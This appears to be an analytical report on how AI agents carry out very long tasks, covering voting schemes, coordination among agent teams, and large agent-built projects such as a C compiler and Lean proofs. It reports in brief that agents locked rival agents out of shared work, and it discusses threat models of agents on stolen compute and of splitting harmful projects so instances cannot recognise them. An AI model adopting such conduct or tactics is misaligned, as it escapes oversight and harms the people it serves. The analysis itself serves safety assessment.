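Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of moves and estimated the cost of the full run from each model's error rate and price. The cheapest proprietary choice was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning. Although o3-mini made fewer errors and gpt-4.1-nano cost less per token, the full run would have cost thousands of dollars more with any of the other proprietary models. They calculated that gpt-4.1-mini needed a lead of three votes, which would give it a 99.9% chance of finishing if its error rate was exactly one in 1,000.

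The run took more than three million model calls. The shortest first-round response was 256 tokens long, so the total was at least roughly 800 million output tokens. Votes on the same move can run in parallel, but in real use the moves would have to run in sequence. At 256 tokens per move, the full sequence would take about 44 days at GPT-6 Astra's speed of 71 tokens per second, and about four days at 750 tokens per second.

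Discarding long and malformed responses helped because such responses often came from confused reasoning. Roughly one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. These responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves, so discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

One move still took 18 votes to decide. The wrong responses misread a list of disks and mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. In the published examples, two responses chose the same illegal move but wrote down different positions afterwards, so they counted as different answers. If the positions had matched, the vote would have been closer.

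### What the method depends on

MAKER had a complete strategy from the start. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a very long procedure. The result therefore provides little evidence about MAKER's task horizon. A person moving one disk per second without a break would need 12 days, but a programmer could write the program in minutes.

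The puzzle's state is also small enough to describe completely in one short message, so a new instance needs only the current position and the last move. Each step has exactly one right answer, so MAKER can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly, which two good paragraphs or two working programs would almost never do.

The hardest condition to verify is that errors are independent. When gpt-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it got none of them wrong both times. This rules out widespread repeated errors, but there could still be a few moves that the model often gets wrong, and one that it usually gets wrong is enough to ruin the run. If the full puzzle contained 100 moves that the model got wrong half the time, a test of this size would find no repeated errors about four times in five.

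### A few hard steps

That happened in *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), which tested models on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, and the models again received a full strategy. The table shows how often they solved it with one isolated instance per move, with voting added (a lead of three votes), and with LEAD, the paper's own method.

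| Model | *n* | Moves | Isolated steps | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

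With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one. The models got most moves right almost every time, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, always because they chose the right move and then miscopied a long row of identical checkers, leaving one out or adding one. The next instance received only the corrupted position, so it could not recover. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, so the difficulty may come more from the notation than from the puzzle.

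LEAD first prompts several instances for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it looks ahead by prompting for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining sequences.

This works because the same move can be hard for a model when it comes first in a response and easy when it comes third. On the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when its response started with that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Without sequences from earlier positions, o4-mini's success rate on the 195-move puzzle fell from 76% to zero.

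Because of the extra context, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt on the 195-move puzzle with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with plain voting. LEAD also relies on disagreement between instances to detect a hard move. On GPT-5.2's longest puzzle, 17 instances often agreed on the same wrong answer, so Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial votes to 70. Different models mostly struggled with different moves, so a mixed group might detect such errors with less compute, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't test one.

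### How finely to cut a task

Voting catches errors only in what the instances vote on. In MAKER, they vote on both the move and the resulting position. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used a different arrangement to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. One instance of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, directed all 196 dependent steps and carried four large numbers from step to step, with exact tools for the arithmetic. The code was correct in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. Another 71 runs produced no code, including some that the researchers aborted.

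When other instances replaced the tools, a vote among three made the arithmetic reliable. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the directing instance passed on a wrong number. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, another repeated error that more votes on the arithmetic could not fix. Success also collapsed when the directing instance did not keep its earlier reasoning in its context. A minimal context suits an instance that makes one move, but not one that tracks the whole procedure.

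Most office work is less uniform than a puzzle, and splitting it into the smallest pieces may not work best. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, split a tax decision into five parts and varied only how many instances shared them. Accuracy was 72% with one instance, 83% with two or three, and 77% with five. With 40 test cases, the gap between 83% and 77% could be chance. But with five instances, 39 of the 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the final decision, which has to combine all the earlier ones.

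*StructRL* (2026) similarly reports that in robot training, success rose and then fell as researchers split long tasks into more subtasks. The success rate was 10 to 17 percentage points lower with an average of 52 subtasks than with five.

### Checks in place of votes

When answers are too long or varied to compare, a system can test each result and retry until one passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out how good the test has to be. As with repeated attempts at a whole task, more retries do not make the accepted results more reliable. To guarantee that all *N* steps are right with probability 1 − *δ*, the share of accepted results that are wrong has to stay below

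$$1-(1-\delta)^{1/N}$$

For a 95% chance of success, the rate of wrong results can be at most about one in 1,950 for a task of 100 steps and one in 20 million for MAKER's task of a million steps. For the 2,000-hour project split into 250 sessions, the limit is about one in 4,900, and few tests of ten hours' work are strict enough to meet it.

Voting can meet such limits because each vote added to the winning answer's lead reduces the error by the same factor, as long as the errors are independent. Repeating the same test on the same result usually adds nothing. Voting among AI judges can even make checking worse. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), it cut one model's score at checking altered mathematical solutions from 76% to 32%.

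The limit from Liu and colleagues applies to the worst case, where no later step can repair an earlier mistake. In software, a later instance can often find and fix a bug, so the tests can be weaker. But the bug has to show up, and the instance that sees it needs enough context to trace the cause.

### From puzzles to open-ended projects

With voting and checks, a model that errs once in a thousand moves can complete a million moves, while better models without them fail on puzzles of fewer than 300. So the number of steps is not a barrier in itself, and the hardest step matters more than the average one. A short task horizon would offer almost no reassurance about a dangerous project that consisted of a known procedure with short, checkable steps, though an ordinary program could do many such procedures. MAKER's method adds most where each step needs a language model's judgment but still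 has one right answer, such as sorting a very large set of documents by fixed rules.

An open-ended project doesn't come with a list of steps. In a long debugging job, several explanations may be worth testing next, so the votes split among them, and the record of what earlier instances ruled out doesn't fit in a short message. Voting on each step also can't correct a bad plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents committing to partial plans that look sensible locally but damage the whole task, and every step of such a plan could win its vote.

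Meyerson and colleagues propose extending the voting to the plan. In a preliminary experiment, some agents suggested ways to split a multiplication problem into simpler parts, and others voted on them. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. But an unfamiliar project may not have a well-known way to split it up, as multiplication does.

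They also argue that tiny steps are safer, because people can audit each one and an instance that sees very little has less opportunity to cause harm. This is plausible if the people who design the procedure have good intentions. If they don't, an instance that sees only one step may have no way to recognise a harmful project and refuse to help.

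## Coordination among agents and what it costs

The instances that solved the million-move puzzle didn't need to communicate with one another, because each received everything it needed in a short message. On most large projects, however, one agent's decisions affect what another should do. Two agents writing parts of the same program have to agree on the names and data formats that connect those parts, and the project needs a way to catch mismatches.

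### Ways to organise a team

Developers mostly use a few arrangements to coordinate agents. The first four in this table come from Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, and the last is how programmers have long shared code.

| Arrangement | Where information goes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers | The orchestrator hands out subtasks and workers return summaries | A finding that matters to another worker has to go through the orchestrator, which may shorten it or drop it |
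| Task queue | Workers claim tasks from a shared list and report when they finish | Workers don't see each other's unfinished work, so two may make incompatible changes |
| Message bus | Agents publish events, and a router passes them to agents that follow the topic | If the router loses or misdirects an event, the work silently doesn't happen |
| Shared forum or database | Every agent reads and writes the same record | Agents repeat each other's work, or keep replying to each other without getting anywhere |
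| Branches and merges | Each agent edits its own copy of the code and then merges it | Edits to the same lines conflict, or they merge cleanly but don't work together |

Some arrangements are also easier to stop than others. A team that relies on an orchestrator or router halts entirely if that component fails, while a team that works through a shared database carries on when any one agent stops.

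How a developer divides the work matters as much as how the agents communicate. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing it by the context each agent needs, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. In one experiment with a separate planner, programmer, tester and reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

### One agent against several on the same budget

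*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled comparison, with 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. Every design had the same tools, prompts and total budget, so a team couldn't score higher simply by doing more work. The newest of the nine models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average success rates for one agent, for independent agents whose answers are merely joined, and for an orchestrator with workers.

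| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Teams of peers that debated with each other did slightly better than one agent on office tasks (66%) and web research (35%).

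Financial analysis is easy to split among agents because one can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. Crafting has to be done in sequence, since each move changes the inventory for the next. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the items and crafted the object in three turns. An orchestrated team used separate agents to look up the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting, even though every agent could already see the inventory. Because the token budget was fixed, the messages between them left fewer tokens for the task than the single agent had.

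Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents but only 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on execution logs, of how much extra work the coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. Across all six benchmarks, the failure rate was 53% for one agent, 63% for independent agents and 54% with an orchestrator. The orchestrator checks the workers' results before combining them, which probably explains most of the difference between the two kinds of team.

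The paper proposes a rule of thumb that adding agents helps if one agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts if it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but the effect behind it fails a stricter statistical test. The rule also failed in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), which tested it on simulated customer-service conversations with smaller models. Teams did 28 percentage points worse than single agents on average, and they did worse even in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. Some of that loss comes from a design flaw, because the teams' orchestrator had to plan without seeing descriptions of the database tools. *MECoBench* (2026) found that most models did better with a second agent in simulated physical tasks,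 with especially large gains for weak and mid-level models.

Many published gains from teams come from making more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single agent that answered only once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also make several attempts. Teams were on average about four percentage points worse than single agents given repeated attempts or equal budgets. In one of the studies, a debate among five agents raised accuracy from 67.0% for a single answer to 71.5%, but a vote among five answers, with no discussion, reached 74.7%.

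A simple model shows when discussion does harm. In each round, let *a* be the chance that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one, and *b* the chance that an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one. Discussion lowers the group's accuracy whenever the share of agents that are already right is above

$$p^*=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With *a* = 20% and *b* = 10%, the threshold is 67%. A group that starts 50% right improves to 55% after one round, while a group that starts 80% right falls to 76%. This would produce a pattern like the 45% rule, but with a threshold that depends on how readily the agents give in to one another.

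Comparing single agents and teams at equal token budgets makes sense for a customer who pays by the token, but it is less useful for judging danger, since someone who runs a thousand instances isn't keeping the total fixed. Anthropic's research assistant, which uses an orchestrator, beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI argues that models of the time could not have used that many tokens well in a single context. Kim and colleagues' trials were also short, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens, so a team on a week-long project might use a much smaller share of its tokens on messages between agents.

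### The token bill

Anthropic says a team of agents typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. Each agent needs its own copy of the context, the agents exchange messages, and every hand-off requires a summary of the results. The extra computation often makes the team slower overall than one agent, even though its members work in parallel.

The overhead also grows with team size. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, doubling a team roughly tripled the number of turns it took. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development, tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

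Anthropic advises developers to start with one agent and split the work only for a specific reason, such as a context that fills up with irrelevant material or searches that can run in parallel. Components that need to communicate constantly should stay with one agent. Some developers spent months building elaborate teams of agents before finding that a better prompt for a single agent worked just as well.

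For the 2,000-hour project, an overhead of 3 to 10 times means using as much computing power as a single agent would in 6,000 to 20,000 hours. A company with spare chips might accept that to finish sooner. The overhead would be a more serious obstacle for agents running on stolen computing power.

### Two agents on the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents coordinate their work without an orchestrator. Each of the 652 tasks consists of two features for the same open-source program. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. Two agents each built one feature in their own copy of the program and could message each other at any time. A task counted as solved only if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

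Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents solved 25% of the tasks, about half as many as a single agent that wrote both features. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps and reduced merge conflicts, but they did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines but poor at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case they divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values that both parts had to use. The researchers read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly said it was doing, and another 32% to an agent not doing what it had promised.

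*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes failures caused by missing information from failures caused by poor teamwork. The experiment gave two agents requests from different developers who didn't know about each other. Some pairs of requests called for incompatible edits to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. Other pairs required the agents to agree on an interface. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

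| Arrangement | Incompatible edits | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Orchestrator with two workers | 58% | 77% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Both at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Both at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Both at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

Letting the agents talk made little difference, but giving each agent the other's request recovered most of the loss. On the incompatible edits, this cost 2.7 times as much as using one agent. A team working for a single developer would normally start with a common goal, so the 16% is weak evidence of how such a team would perform. The orchestrator's results are a better guide, at only 4 to 9 points below those of one agent.

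Working in sequence also causes problems, because an agent can overwrite the work of the one before it. The second agent did this in 15% of hand-offs when it saw only the current code, and in 30% when it could also see the history of edits. With the history, it often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at its own task.

### Eighty agents and a game

Anthropic tried much larger groups in the game-building experiment in which 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups were told only to form teams. Others had prescribed roles, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing, or a chief executive agent that assigned the work. The choice of instructions made little difference.

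The choice of model made a large difference. Anthropic counted how many pull requests (proposals to merge a branch into the shared code) the agents merged. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, and a smaller share in larger groups | Agents worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
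| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but they abandoned most of these when they ran into conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by not editing each other's files. That works when a project has separate parts, but in a tightly connected project some agent has to change code that others depend on. Sonnet 5 was the only model that changed such code and still merged most of its work.

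All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, which more coordination wouldn't fix. Merged pull requests therefore measure whether agents can combine their work, but are little evidence of the quality of the result.

### Facts that only one agent has

Discussion should help agents most when each has information the others lack. Psychologists test this in people with "hidden profile" tasks. Anthropic gave such a task to groups of four agents, who had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

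One agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17–36%. Chance was 50%, so for most models the discussion mainly confirmed what the agents already believed. Human groups make the same mistake. People don't mention what only they know, or they drop it once the others agree.

Coordination matters for long projects because an agent working on one part learns things the others don't know. If an agent finds that the plan rests on a false assumption, it has to tell the others, and they have to take it seriously. An orchestrator helps only if the agent's summary includes the finding.

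### Training models to work in parallel

Until recently, developers set up teams of agents mostly by writing prompts. The instructions for Anthropic's research assistant specified the roles, such as a subagent for citations, and how many agents to start. In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that companies would instead train models to decide when to start other instances and how to divide the work.

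The Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model it released in January 2026, to delegate tasks to worker agents. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, the agent that delegates, and left the workers unchanged so that a good result reflected better delegation.

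An orchestrator in training tends to go back to doing everything itself, one step at a time. To prevent this, Moonshot added a small reward for starting workers. But the orchestrator could then earn rewards by starting workers with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot also rewarded subtasks the workers finished. Moonshot gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero during training, leaving only the reward for a good result.

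Moonshot also changed how it counted steps. Its measure, critical steps, adds up the orchestrator's own steps and, for each round of parallel work, the steps of the slowest worker:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes two steps and then starts three workers, which take 10, 14 and 20 steps. The total is 46 steps, but only 22 are critical: the orchestrator's 2 and the longest worker's 20. Starting more workers lowers the critical step count only if it shortens the longest piece, so a limit on critical steps pushes the orchestrator to divide the work evenly. The critical step count is essentially the span of the work, measured in steps.

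Moonshot reports that the trained orchestrator can direct up to 100 workers and finishes some tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. That speedup is modest for so many workers, as one would expect on tasks with long chains of dependent steps. The method is easiest to use where a program can score the result, so it may help less with the open-ended work on which teams struggle most.

### Whether newer models lose less

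Anthropic's tests are the best evidence because they compare several generations of models on the same task. Newer models merged far more of their work, and Mythos 5 did much better than the rest on the hidden-profile test. In a third experiment, three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at the start. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The trend isn't smooth, though, since agents running Mythos-class models often locked the others out before reaching one.

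Results on coding tasks have improved too. In a later run that CooperBench (2026) published in May, two agents sharing a Git repository solved 51% of the tasks, compared with 56% for one agent, so the gap had fallen from about half to five percentage points. Adding a team leader, a shared task list and a shared notepad raised the pair's result to 61%, above the single agent's. Better tools probably explain some of the improvement, because the agents in the original experiment couldn't see each other's code.

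Large losses remain when agents serve different people and nobody is in charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for one agent that served everyone. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

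But some of these losses were easy to fix. Teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent when they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value. In a simulated clinic, a few extra instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for one agent with the ordinary instructions. The agents could evidently do the work but didn't take it on without explicit instructions.

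Coordination losses seem to be shrinking with newer models, fastest where the agents share a goal and one of them sees the whole project. Agents working on a dangerous project would probably be organised this way, with no reason to hide their instructions from each other. The large losses among agents acting for people who don't know each other are therefore weak grounds for reassurance. There would be stronger grounds if a project's parts were so closely connected that no orchestrator could keep track of them, but experiments with two agents or with artificial games can't show how common such projects are.

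## What teams of agents have built

Since January 2026, companies have used teams of agents to build a C compiler and a web browser, and to write computer-checked versions of two very long mathematical proofs. These projects are much larger than the coordination experiments, but much less controlled. The companies ran each project only once or twice and chose which results to publish. The published results are therefore good evidence of what teams can do under favourable conditions, but not of how often teams fail.

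### A C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions that a processor can run. Working from scratch and without internet access, they took two weeks, read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

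The harness was simple and had no orchestrator. Most agents picked the next obvious problem. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, did the work in its own copy of the code, merged the result and deleted the file. The harness then started a new session with an empty context. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, or about nine a day for each agent, so it depended on hand-offs between sessions as much as on parallel work.

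Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of the effort into tests. This meant finding good test suites, writing scripts to build open-source programs with the new compiler, and adding tests whenever the agents made a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. The tests printed only a few lines, because long logs fill up an agent's context, and had a fast mode that ran a 1% or 10% sample, because agents left alone would spend hours running tests.

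The work was easy to divide while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

Carlini got them moving again with GCC, an established compiler that was known to handle the kernel:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with the new compiler.
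2. If the kernel works, the bug isn't in the files that the new compiler handled.
3. If it doesn't, recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down where the bug is.

Using GCC to compile most of the files let agents fix different bugs in different files. Before, each bug had been hidden behind the previous one, so agents had to fix them in order. A person came up with this solution, so this doesn't show whether the agents could have found it themselves. It also requires a finished compiler to compare with, and most new software has no such reference.

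The compiler still has serious gaps. It relies on GCC for a small part of Linux's start-up code on ordinary PC processors, and its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, are buggy. Even with all optimisations turned off, GCC produces more efficient programs. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that AI now automates implementation, which makes design and judgment more important.

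### A browser and a copy of SQLite

In January 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they ran for close to a week, wrote more than a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as the compiler took.

Cursor first gave all the agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three. A version without locks ran more smoothly, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each completed one task without worrying about the rest, and a judge decided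 at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

The browser was less useful than the compiler. One of Cursor's engineers told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't yet replace Chrome with it. Lin later wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software". The project does show that hundreds of agents can keep adding to the same code for a week.

Cursor's next large test is better evidence because it measured the finished product. The agents had to write their own version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to its source code, its tests, a working copy or the internet. Cursor graded the result on a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and never told the agents that the suite existed.

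Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours they passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, and all four eventually passed 100%. The runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. In the cheapest run, Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and a much cheaper model, Composer 2.5, wrote the code.

Given the same task, models and time, the system that had built the browser did worse, scoring between 11% and 77%. One of its runs saved 68,000 changes in the first two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace. But it produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts and three separate packages for the same database language, and Cursor stopped it early. The new system used shared design documents, a neutral agent to settle conflicts and several kinds of reviewer. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had almost certainly seen it in training, which may have helped both systems.

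### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. Mathematicians had begun a joint effort in 2024 to write a Lean proof and expected it to take years. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. The agents' Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

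Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts.

The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build it, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can split a difficult statement into smaller ones, and any other agent can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Because the platform tracks the project's state, no agent has to remember it or work it out from another agent's notes.

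The statements also make it easier for agents to work in parallel. A proof relies only on the wording of the statements it uses, so one agent can prove a theorem while another is still proving a lemma that the theorem depends on. This wastes effort if the lemma turns out to be false. In reasoning Anthropic published from the run, Claude works through the algebra of a statement about one curve to decide whether the statement is true. By the second day the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems.

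People supplied the platform and a published proof for the agents to follow, in which three other mathematicians had simplified Wiles's proof. The researcher Tianyi Peng also occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as which theorem to finish soon. Lean checked the proof, and a separate program confirmed that its final statement matched the standard one.

In November Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. They finished in 28.7 hours, according to Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. They used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But the agents started with a lot of help:

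- a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the final theorem and 59 milestones, each with a one-line description
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the theorem
- the definitions that the statements use
- 47 lemmas already proved in the first project

One agent led the other 999, with instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts. The agents shared a code repository and an ordinary database, which they used to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left. So this model could keep track of the project with general-purpose tools, although the list of milestones did some of what Prove2Me's tree had done before.

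The second team finished in about a ninth of the time and used a third as many tokens, so it produced tokens about three times as fast in total. It had at least ten times as many agents, so each one produced tokens much more slowly on average than in the first run. Presumably many agents spent long periods waiting for Lean or for work, though the models may also have run at different speeds. Most of the potential speedup from using a thousand agents instead of a few dozen was therefore lost. The head start and the newer model probably account for much of the saving in tokens.

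The second team wrote roughly 2 billion tokens, which would take one person more than nine years to read without stopping at 400 tokens a minute. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to read them all. Agents can also do this kind of work on smaller budgets. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to have agents formalise Vinogradov's theorem, a well-known result about sums of three primes, in three days.

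### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them takes up about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents translated the proof into Lean in 24 days. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines, more than three times as many as the first Fermat proof.

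People did more in this project than in either Fermat run. Axiom Math's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 contributors. The agents also started from a blueprint of the proof. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks.

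Lean made it impossible to overlook mistakes in the original proof. Most were typographical errors or missing assumptions, but 34 were substantial enough for Axiom to list as noteworthy deviations. The most serious was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the published argument contained a false claim. The project found another way to prove the theorem, which required a new theorem. A team following a plan from the literature may therefore still have to repair the plan.

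The Feit–Thompson theorem, just one part of the classification, took 15 people six years to formalise, according to another Chinese report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). The report covers a separate AI project at Tsinghua University, which formalised Feit–Thompson and three other theorems from the classification in about seven months.

The Tsinghua project also shows how much of this work agents can do in parallel. Its network for one theorem contains 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of dependencies is 458 layers deep. If every statement took equally long and agents proved each one only after those it depends on, no team could finish more than about 66 times faster than one agent. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster.

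### Longer horizons on easily checked work

The same pattern appears in projects with much less preparation. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt describes running agents under a home-made orchestrator in early 2026, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Two of the projects were software that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them.

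One of the programs matched or nearly beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to clean up the code or keep going.

From these runs and others, including the C compiler, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon was somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas, given a budget similar to what people would cost. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected a factor of 4, and a factor well above 100 is also plausible. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, Greenblatt thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Together, these estimates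 imply that horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on the work that is easiest to check than on ordinary work at an AI company.

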